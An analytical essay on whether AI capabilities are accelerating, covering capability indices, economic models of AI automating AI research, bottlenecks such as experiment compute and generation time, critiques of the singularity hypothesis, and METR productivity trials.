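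Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out a version of the method for a related index of mathematical ability. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one. A third model that has taken both shows how much harder the second test is, and so makes the other two comparable. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

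In an analysis going back to late 2021, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether this was a single change of pace or a continuing acceleration. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to early data on four measures of AI ability. It compared each curve's predictions with the next six months of data, then added another data point and repeated the test. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and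 one for earlier models, gave the best predictions. On individual measures, some curves that keep getting steeper did about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

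Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that progress ran at 6 points a year for earlier models and 14 points a year for reasoning models. The switch to reasoning models also brought a jump of nearly 5 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The scores of the reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 lie close to a single straight line.

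The scores of November 2026 were above that line, which gives 168 points when extended to early November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. That score is about five months ahead of the line. The record had risen at about twice the usual pace since June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

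This could be the start of a second acceleration, but 174 is only at the edge of the range expected from the old trend, and each score is uncertain by about three points. A METR study of Anthropic that included unreleased models also found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. The case for an acceleration is weaker when only public models are counted, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

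### What a straight line on the index means

A straight line on the ECI could be consistent with almost any kind of growth in what AI can do. As with Elo ratings in chess, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor, so when scores rise in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially.

The time horizon gives a similar result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which criticizes both measures, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months and grow sevenfold in a year. The same progress is linear in ECI points and exponential in hours, and neither unit is the correct one.

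An intelligence explosion depends on how much research AI systems can do, and that amount might accelerate even if progress on an index is steady. In Jones's model of research bottlenecks, if the bottlenecks are moderately strong, automating a share s of the tasks at no cost multiplies the progress that a given budget buys by 1/(1 − s)². If s rose by ten percentage points a year, the results would be as follows.

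| Year | Share of research tasks automated | Progress for a given budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4-fold |
| 1 | 60% | 6-fold |
| 2 | 70% | 11-fold |
| 3 | 80% | 25-fold |
| 4 | 90% | 100-fold |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

Linear growth in automation would then produce hyperbolic growth in research. The model reaches infinity because it assumes that automated tasks take no time and cost nothing, so it would fail before year 5, but the acceleration before that could be real.

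Like the time between mistakes in Ord's example, the time horizon could become infinite even when little has changed. If a model's success rate levelled off at 51% on long tasks, its 50% horizon would be infinite, while its 80% horizon might still be a few hours.

The nearly constant slope since late 2024 is evidence against a hyperbola that is about to reach infinity, because even the logarithm of the time horizon would then curve sharply upwards. It is much weaker evidence against a hyperbola that reaches infinity decades from now, because the logarithm would still look almost straight.

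### The price of a fixed level of ability

The cost of reaching a given test score avoids some of these problems because it is measured in dollars. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. The cost of DNA sequencing, one of the fastest-falling in Farmer and Lafond's data, halved every ten months.

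How fast the price falls depends heavily on the test and the score. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the price of reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall works out to more than 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold a year.

Both rates are extremely fast, but neither shows whether the halving time is getting shorter. The figures also describe abilities that AI already has. A company can make an old level of performance much cheaper without improving its best model, and a cheap model that scores 75% may still be useless for harder problems.

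Falling prices still matter for a feedback loop because they let a research budget buy more AI labour. If a model is good enough to do a research task, a 13-fold fall in its price lets a laboratory run 13 times as many copies for the same money. Whether those copies produce 13 times as much research depends on the remaining bottlenecks.

### Famous problems solved per year

Solved mathematical problems are a more direct measure of research output. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong contributor djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, 32 were resolved, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most in any single year of that period was four, so the recent pace, equivalent to 64 a year, is 16 times the old record.

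Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures do not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement.

This is the clearest sign in any of these series that AI has greatly increased the output of a field of research. But the number of problems solved can rise suddenly even when ability rises steadily. Suppose that 100 problems have difficulties spread evenly between 160 and 180 on some scale, and the best model's ability rises by a steady 14 points a year. The best model solves none of the problems until its ability reaches 160, then solves 70 a year until none are left, about 17 months later.

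At the recent pace, the 68 problems remaining on the real list would run out in about a year, although they may well be harder than the ones already solved. The count also depends on how much computing power companies choose to devote to famous problems. It leaves out finding new questions and explaining results so that other people can use them. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because computers can check proofs and there are no experiments to wait for.

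### A singularity on a Tuesday

In February 2026, Cam Pedersen used AI data to calculate a date for the singularity, to the millisecond. The blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, is partly a joke, but it gives enough detail to show where such dates come from. Pedersen collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys, on a logarithmic scale
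- the time between releases of leading models
- the share of code written by Copilot, an AI programming assistant
- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour on the preprint server arXiv over the previous 12 months.

Pedersen fitted each of them with the hyperbola

y = k/(tₛ − t) + c

where tₛ is the date of the singularity and k and c are constants that differ between series. He chose this function because it becomes infinite at a finite date.

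He first tried to find the single date that best fit all five series, but the fit kept improving as he moved the date further into the future. A hyperbola with a distant singularity is almost a straight line. If k is set to m·tₛ², the curve near t = 0 is approximately a constant plus mt + mt²/tₛ, and the last term, which makes the curve bend, shrinks toward zero as tₛ grows. For data that follow a straight line, the best-fitting date is therefore the latest one the search allows.

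Pedersen then looked for series that fitted a particular date better than any later one. Only the count of papers about emergence did, and it gave a Tuesday in 2034 as the date of the singularity. Without this series, the date moved to the end of the search range, while removing any of the others did not change it. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

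So the date came entirely from how often researchers wrote about a fashionable topic. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate and that only human excitement was accelerating. The claim about machines is no more reliable than the date. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code are percentages, so they cannot rise above 100 however capable AI becomes. The Copilot series has only two data points, so a curve with two adjustable constants fits it perfectly. The logarithmic scale for tokens per dollar turns exponential growth into a straight line.

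The choice of function matters as much as the choice of series. Suppose a count of papers is 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. An exponential fits all three points and never becomes infinite, but Pedersen's hyperbola, with k = 12 and c = −2, also fits them and becomes infinite in year 4. If the count doubles again to 8 in year 3, the hyperbola through the latest three points becomes infinite in year 5. As long as the doubling continues, this method will put the singularity two years after the most recent data.

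## Models of AI improving AI and the estimates they rest on

Past records show that AI progress sped up around 2024, but they cannot show what would happen if AI systems did all the research that improves AI. To study this, researchers have borrowed an equation from the economics of innovation. In its simplest version, full automation leads to an intelligence explosion if the returns to research effort (r) are above 1. Most published estimates of r for AI software are above 1, but they come from weak data, and the simplest version omits several things that could slow AI's self-improvement.

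### From human researchers to AI researchers

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed that research improves a technology at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is ½, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work or have to coordinate. The exponent β is the one that Bloom and colleagues estimated for chips and for the whole economy, using the same equation with λ = 1. With a fixed number of researchers and β = ½, ideas get harder to find so quickly that the percentage growth rate falls by 29% every time A doubles.

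Ord shows how recent models get much faster growth out of the same equation. They suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and they let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed for the same work. The research workforce is then L = CA, where C is the available computing power, and a company that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. Putting CA in place of L gives

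dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this becomes dA/dt = kA^p, with a feedback exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity if p > 1, that is, if λ > β. Dividing by β gives the condition r = λ/β > 1.

The two conditions are equivalent, but p can differ between cases with the same r. With λ = 1 and β = ½, r is 2 and p is 1.5. With λ = ½ and β = ¼, r is still 2 but p is 1.25. In this model, r determines whether growth accelerates and p determines how quickly.

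An automated research workforce could be far larger than the human one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per task on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way, while the leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

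Adding more researchers may not make up for a lack of talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in a standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Because that is implausible, the paper separates efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The objection is fair, but it could make an explosion either less or more likely. If many mediocre researchers cannot replace a brilliant one, extra efficiency is worth less than the model assumes, and extra capability is worth more.

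### Estimating r from past progress

The percentage growth rate in Jones's equation is δL^λ A^(−β). If software has improved at a steady percentage rate while the workforce grew, the extra researchers must have exactly made up for the increasing difficulty. This requires λg_L = βg_A, where g_L and g_A are the growth rates of the workforce and of software efficiency, so

r = λ/β = g_A/g_L

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If research effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 1.5.

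Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this idea to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected estimates of how quickly better software had reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, running (2012–2017) | 15 months |
| Image recognition, training (2012–2019) | 16 months |
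| Translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| Playing Go, training | 4 months |
| Playing the video game Dota, training | 25 days |
| Large language models, training (2012–2023) | 8 months |
| Large language models, running cost (from late 2021) | 3.6 months |

The last figure includes the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so it overstates software progress. The eight-month figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, and it leaves out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. Eth and Davidson settled on about six months for both training and running models. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

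Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates of r later in 2025. Their central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. If r were 0.73 and λ were 1, each doubling would take about 30% longer than the one before.

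Even these wide intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field, but language models also use ideas from computer vision and other neighbouring fields. If the number of researchers in those fields grew more slowly than the number they counted, total effort grew more slowly than they estimated and the true r is higher, while faster growth would make it lower.

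The rapid growth of computing power throughout the period causes a bigger problem. Some software improvements help mainly in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers use a lot of computing power than when they use little. Some of the progress counted as software progress in the estimates may therefore have depended on more chips, in which case r would fall once the supply of chips stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out progress in fine-tuning and in the tools that models use, which biases them in the other direction.

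### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's numbers to calculate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39 and each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, or eight and a half doublings.

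The same curve becomes infinite after 19 months, only two months later. On any hyperbola, the percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, so it reaches ten times its starting value when 90% of the original wait has passed. The 17-month figure therefore comes from the part of the curve where the model is most likely to have failed already. By then, software would have to be more than 350 times as efficient as at the start.

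The value λ = 1.40 is also hard to believe. Ord's version of the equation requires λ to be at most 1, because extra researchers get in each other's way, whereas 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If a company's workforce suddenly grew 10,000-fold, from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, progress would be 400,000 times as fast with λ = 1.40, and the first doubling would take 30 seconds instead of 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues avoid this absurd result by starting the calculation at today's pace, but the high λ still shortens every later doubling. The table keeps their r of 1.39 and lowers λ.

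| λ | β | p | Progress ten times as fast | Curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 23 months | 26 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 44 months | 49 months |

A record of steady growth determines only the ratio λ/β, so it cannot show which row is right. Most people would still call a tenfold acceleration within 44 months an intelligence explosion. A lower λ affects the timing more than the conclusion, as long as r is above 1 and nothing else slows progress.

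Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Their co-authors include well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's argument.

### Whether current gains are large enough

Acceleration might begin before AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already helps researchers enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

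- the returns to research effort, r, where effort now includes computing power as well as people
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the number of ECI points that a proportional gain in software efficiency brings.

They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r equals 1. They estimate the last number from the relation between computing power and ECI scores. It comes to 6.5, so a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points. Acceleration then requires each ECI point to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

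The gains so far appear to be below this threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point, while meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the 16 points. People tend to overestimate such gains, so the true figure is probably lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that each point now adds more than it used to.

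The value of r strongly affects this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how much software improves each year, and these have very different implications if research effort triples every year.

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training run, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (main training run, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
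| 3-fold (main training run, the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all software improvements) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all software improvements, later estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. The loop was therefore probably, though not certainly, still too weak to do so in September 2026.

The laboratories have data that could settle much of this. Outsiders don't know what share of research spending goes on running AI systems that do research, and they have only poor estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour is growing that fast, total research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year, and the same software progress would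 imply a lower r.

### Computing power for experiments

AI systems doing research would need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run, which the simple model leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. Millions of AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

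Ho and Whitfill worked out how much this could matter. Suppose research effort is L^(1/3) K^(2/3), where L is the number of researchers, K is the computing power for experiments, and the exponents are each input's approximate share of spending. Doubling the number of researchers while K stays fixed then raises research effort by only 26%. The effective r falls to a third of its original value, so central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6 and the feedback loop fades.

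This calculation may be too pessimistic because better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can run ten times as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Forethought considers this a plausible way round the shortage.

More efficient software does not allow more experiments if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Suppose a company must test each idea at one-hundredth of the scale of its largest training run. The computing power for that run is then enough for 100 tests. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the company can use the same chips to train a model that would previously have needed ten times as many. But the model trained in each test must grow by the same factor, so those chips still allow only 100 tests.

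Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power, using changes in the relative cost of the two at AI companies. The answer depended on whether experiments had to grow along with the largest models. If they did, researchers could not make up for a shortage of chips, and a software-only explosion was impossible. If they did not, researchers could make up for the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but nobody knows how far that method extends.

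Better algorithms may also bring no improvement without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until T also rises.

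Data could limit progress in a similar way. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that, after 2028, the internet will not supply enough new text to sustain even the current rate of progress. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where programs can check the answers, as in much AI research, but feedback in biology is often slow and expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only in easily checked work than across all kinds of ability. The part of AI research that depends on judgement could then slow the rest.

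### Tasks that AI cannot do and feedback between fields

How much the remaining human work limits research depends on whether it keeps shrinking. In Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks, if AI never learns to do the last 5% of tasks, research can speed up at most 400-fold with moderately strong bottlenecks, or 20-fold with the strongest possible ones. If the human share of tasks halves every year and bottlenecks are moderately strong, the speed of progress quadruples every year until something else limits it.

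Using a more general model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. However, Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

AI may also improve some kinds of software much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that a system has to complete one after the other, so the total computing power needed is the sum of what each uses. Suppose that each uses 1 unit. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency less than doubles. The result is a growth spurt that ends when the other process uses nearly all of the computing power.

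Feedback between fields works in the opposite direction. Davidson and colleagues model several research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in the others. Suppose that doubling the level of software multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, and the pace of hardware progress by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Suppose also that doubling the level of hardware multiplies the pace of hardware progress by 1.6 and the pace of software progress by 1.3. Neither field can raise its percentage growth rate alone, because when its level doubles, its pace less than doubles. But if both levels double, the pace of each field is multiplied by 2^1.1, or about 2.1, so both percentage growth rates rise.

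Their model also has an economic loop, in which AI increases output and some of the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. An explosion in this model does not require r for software alone to be above 1, so estimates below 1 would not rule one out.

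However, it assumes full automation of software research, so it is not a forecast. The additional loops are also slower than the software loop. A new algorithm can go into use almost at once, but chip factories and power stations take years to build, and AI has so far had little effect on economy-wide output.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research would. An estimate based only on the leading organisation could therefore understate the feedback.

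### Why generation time matters

In the 17-month calculation, successive doublings of software efficiency take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. From the third doubling onwards, each doubling would take less time than one such training run. For that to happen, companies would have to improve models without retraining them, train them much faster, or gain more than a doubling from each run.

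Ord argues that models of an intelligence explosion should explicitly include generation time, the time between an improved AI system and the next one it helps to build. A smooth equation such as dA/dt = kA^p has no generation time, because every tiny improvement immediately speeds up further research, whereas real improvements come in steps.

In a hypothetical, very strong loop, a system starts with ability A = 1 and adds A² to its ability in each three-month round.

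| Time | Ability |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 6 months | 6 |
| 9 months | 42 |
| 12 months | 1,806 |
| 15 months | About 3.3 million |

Ability in the step-by-step version grows faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. Under the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time counted in rounds, ability becomes infinite after three months, when it has only doubled in the step-by-step version.

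A singularity can also occur even if the improvements don't grow. Suppose that each round adds 1 to A, but the rounds take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into six months, and A becomes infinite. Ord proves that a loop of this kind has a finite-time singularity only if the generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite and the improvements add up to an unlimited total. Any minimum generation time, however short, therefore rules out a singularity.

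Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. The fastest loops might take seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that connects it to its tools. But that software is only a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Better training methods take months to put into use, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Faster AI would shorten many of these times but would not bring them all close to zero.

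The best reason to expect large reductions is Forethought's argument that more efficient algorithms shorten training runs as well as experiments. Ord accepts this but expects the reductions to stop at some limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that once research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits how fast feedback can amplify progress, and that rising difficulty can later end the amplification.

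If each round of improvement has a minimum length, Ord expects growth to pass through several phases. Human researchers first produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over, rounds become shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth may settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually ability levels off. If each round took at least three months and only doubled software efficiency, the pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation would never rise above one and a half times its starting value. For the pace to reach ten times its starting value with three-month rounds, each round would have to make software about 100 times as efficient.

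The standard model also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could delay a singularity even when past growth rates seem to imply one. A million researchers cannot finish a chain of experiments in five minutes if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Economists have tested Jones's equation mainly on research workforces that grew by a few per cent a year, so it may be badly wrong for a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few months.

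Given Ord's result, returns measured above 1 over a limited period are some evidence for an explosion, but they do not show how far it would go. Ord suggests that laboratories report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

### Thorstad's case and a reply

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is far more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence. His reasons for doubt are that research productivity is falling, that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, that computers eventually run into physical and financial limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. His argument does not depend on any estimate of r.

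Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The model's β term already allows for increasing difficulty, and growth could be very large before reaching physical limits. Whether gains count as linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as with chess ratings.

Thorstad's demand for stronger evidence is harder to answer. Most of the intervals around the best estimates of r include values below 1, and a reasonable assumption about experiments could bring all the central values below 1.

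Thorstad also criticises an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who developed Good's idea in 2010. The argument relies on each gain in intelligence bringing a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Thorstad doubts that this would continue, because of diminishing returns. Even if it did, the percentage growth rate would not necessarily rise. If every generation were 10% better than the last and took the same time to build, growth would be exponential, with a constant percentage rate.

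*Rebooting the Singularity*, a philosophical reply to such criticisms, defends a weak version of the hypothesis separately from the strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety, and that evidence from machine learning makes the strong version plausible.

The weak version avoids much of Thorstad's case, because a limited burst of progress does not require r to stay above 1 indefinitely. With Chan and colleagues' values, progress would become twice as fast after fewer than three doublings of software efficiency, which would take about nine and a half months. Ord similarly argues that AI could be dangerous even if progress did not keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and no faster, the world would have one year to adapt to what would otherwise have been a decade of progress.

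## Experiments and workplace data on AI doing AI research

The most direct way to find out whether AI already speeds up research is to compare people working with and without it. METR has run two such trials with programmers, whose work makes up a large part of AI research. AI companies have data on the research itself, but they mostly publish how much they use AI rather than how much faster it makes them.

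### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes METR's first trial. The 16 participants had spent years contributing to large open-source projects. Each listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, because developers might otherwise have used it for the easy ones. Most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

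Tasks took 19% longer on average when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

Nate Rush, one of the study's researchers, said in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") that the study could not yet explain this gap. Quentin Anthony, a participant, suggested that developers keep asking AI to solve a whole problem at once because it is more fun, even when it rarely works.

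The trial was small, its participants knew their code unusually well, and the tools are now far out of date, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is in late 2026. The gap between what participants believed and what was measured still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

### A second trial that many developers avoided

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

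| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because some developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

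Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, cutting the total from 20 hours to 15. If the developer submits only the five tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial would show no effect.

Task times were also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup are more likely to be too low than too high. The second trial therefore weakens any claim that AI slows programmers down, but it cannot show how large the gain is.

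Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but they depend on workers' own estimates of its effect, which were wrong in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in May that technical workers estimated AI made them a median of three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The first trial, which was running at that time, measured a slowdown, although among different people.

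### The budget at which people become better value

An intelligence explosion would require AI agents that can do research on their own. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this ability with an expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets, and the person is at larger ones.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to under 90 seconds. Two of the most active contestants told METR that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

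METR then ran AI agents six times, starting from a March 2026 training-time record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, although METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs. METR estimates that people would need to spend $3,000 to cut training time by 1.2%, or about one second.

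The human side of the comparison is weak because it depends on two interviews and a language model's estimates of how long past contributions took. The agents also used computing power wastefully, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR does not expect a more efficient set-up to change the horizons dramatically. A larger limitation is that the test leaves out people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens.

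If agents gave better value than people at every budget, the two curves would never cross and there would be no expenditure horizon. If this were true across all of AI research, it would count as full automation by many definitions.

### Easy improvements and hard ones

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents start well and then fall behind. They compare an agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly but cannot reach the top of the tree. The share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

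λe^(−hx − ay) + (1 − λ)e^(−hx)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and h and a are the rates at which they find improvements. Spending on the agent appears only in the first term, so it never affects the hard improvements.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, the agent can find 40 of them, and it finds those five times as fast per dollar as people do (h = 0.1 and a = 0.5).

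| Units of money spent | Improvements people find alone | Improvements the agent finds alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 25 |
| 4 | 33 | 35 |
| 5 | 39 | 37 |
| 10 | 63 | 40 |
| 20 | 86 | 40 |

The expenditure horizon here is about 4.4 units, but the best plan in this model is to spend about two units on the agent and everything after that on people. People would have needed 2.9 units to find the agent's 25 improvements, so the plan saves 0.9 units. After that, people find the remaining improvements at the same percentage rate as before, so progress jumps once and does not stay faster. Someone who stopped the test after one unit would find the agent ahead by 65% and might wrongly conclude that AI makes research 65% faster.

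Running the agent a second time does not repeat the jump, because the easy improvements have already been made. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of one week to one month of professional work to a well-studied problem before getting stuck.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve a small training program for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of 11%. Karpathy considered the changes real but not novel. In the NanoGPT speedrun contest, AI systems contributed gains of about 1% each by rearranging calculations, while Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, brought a gain of 21% and is now widely used elsewhere.

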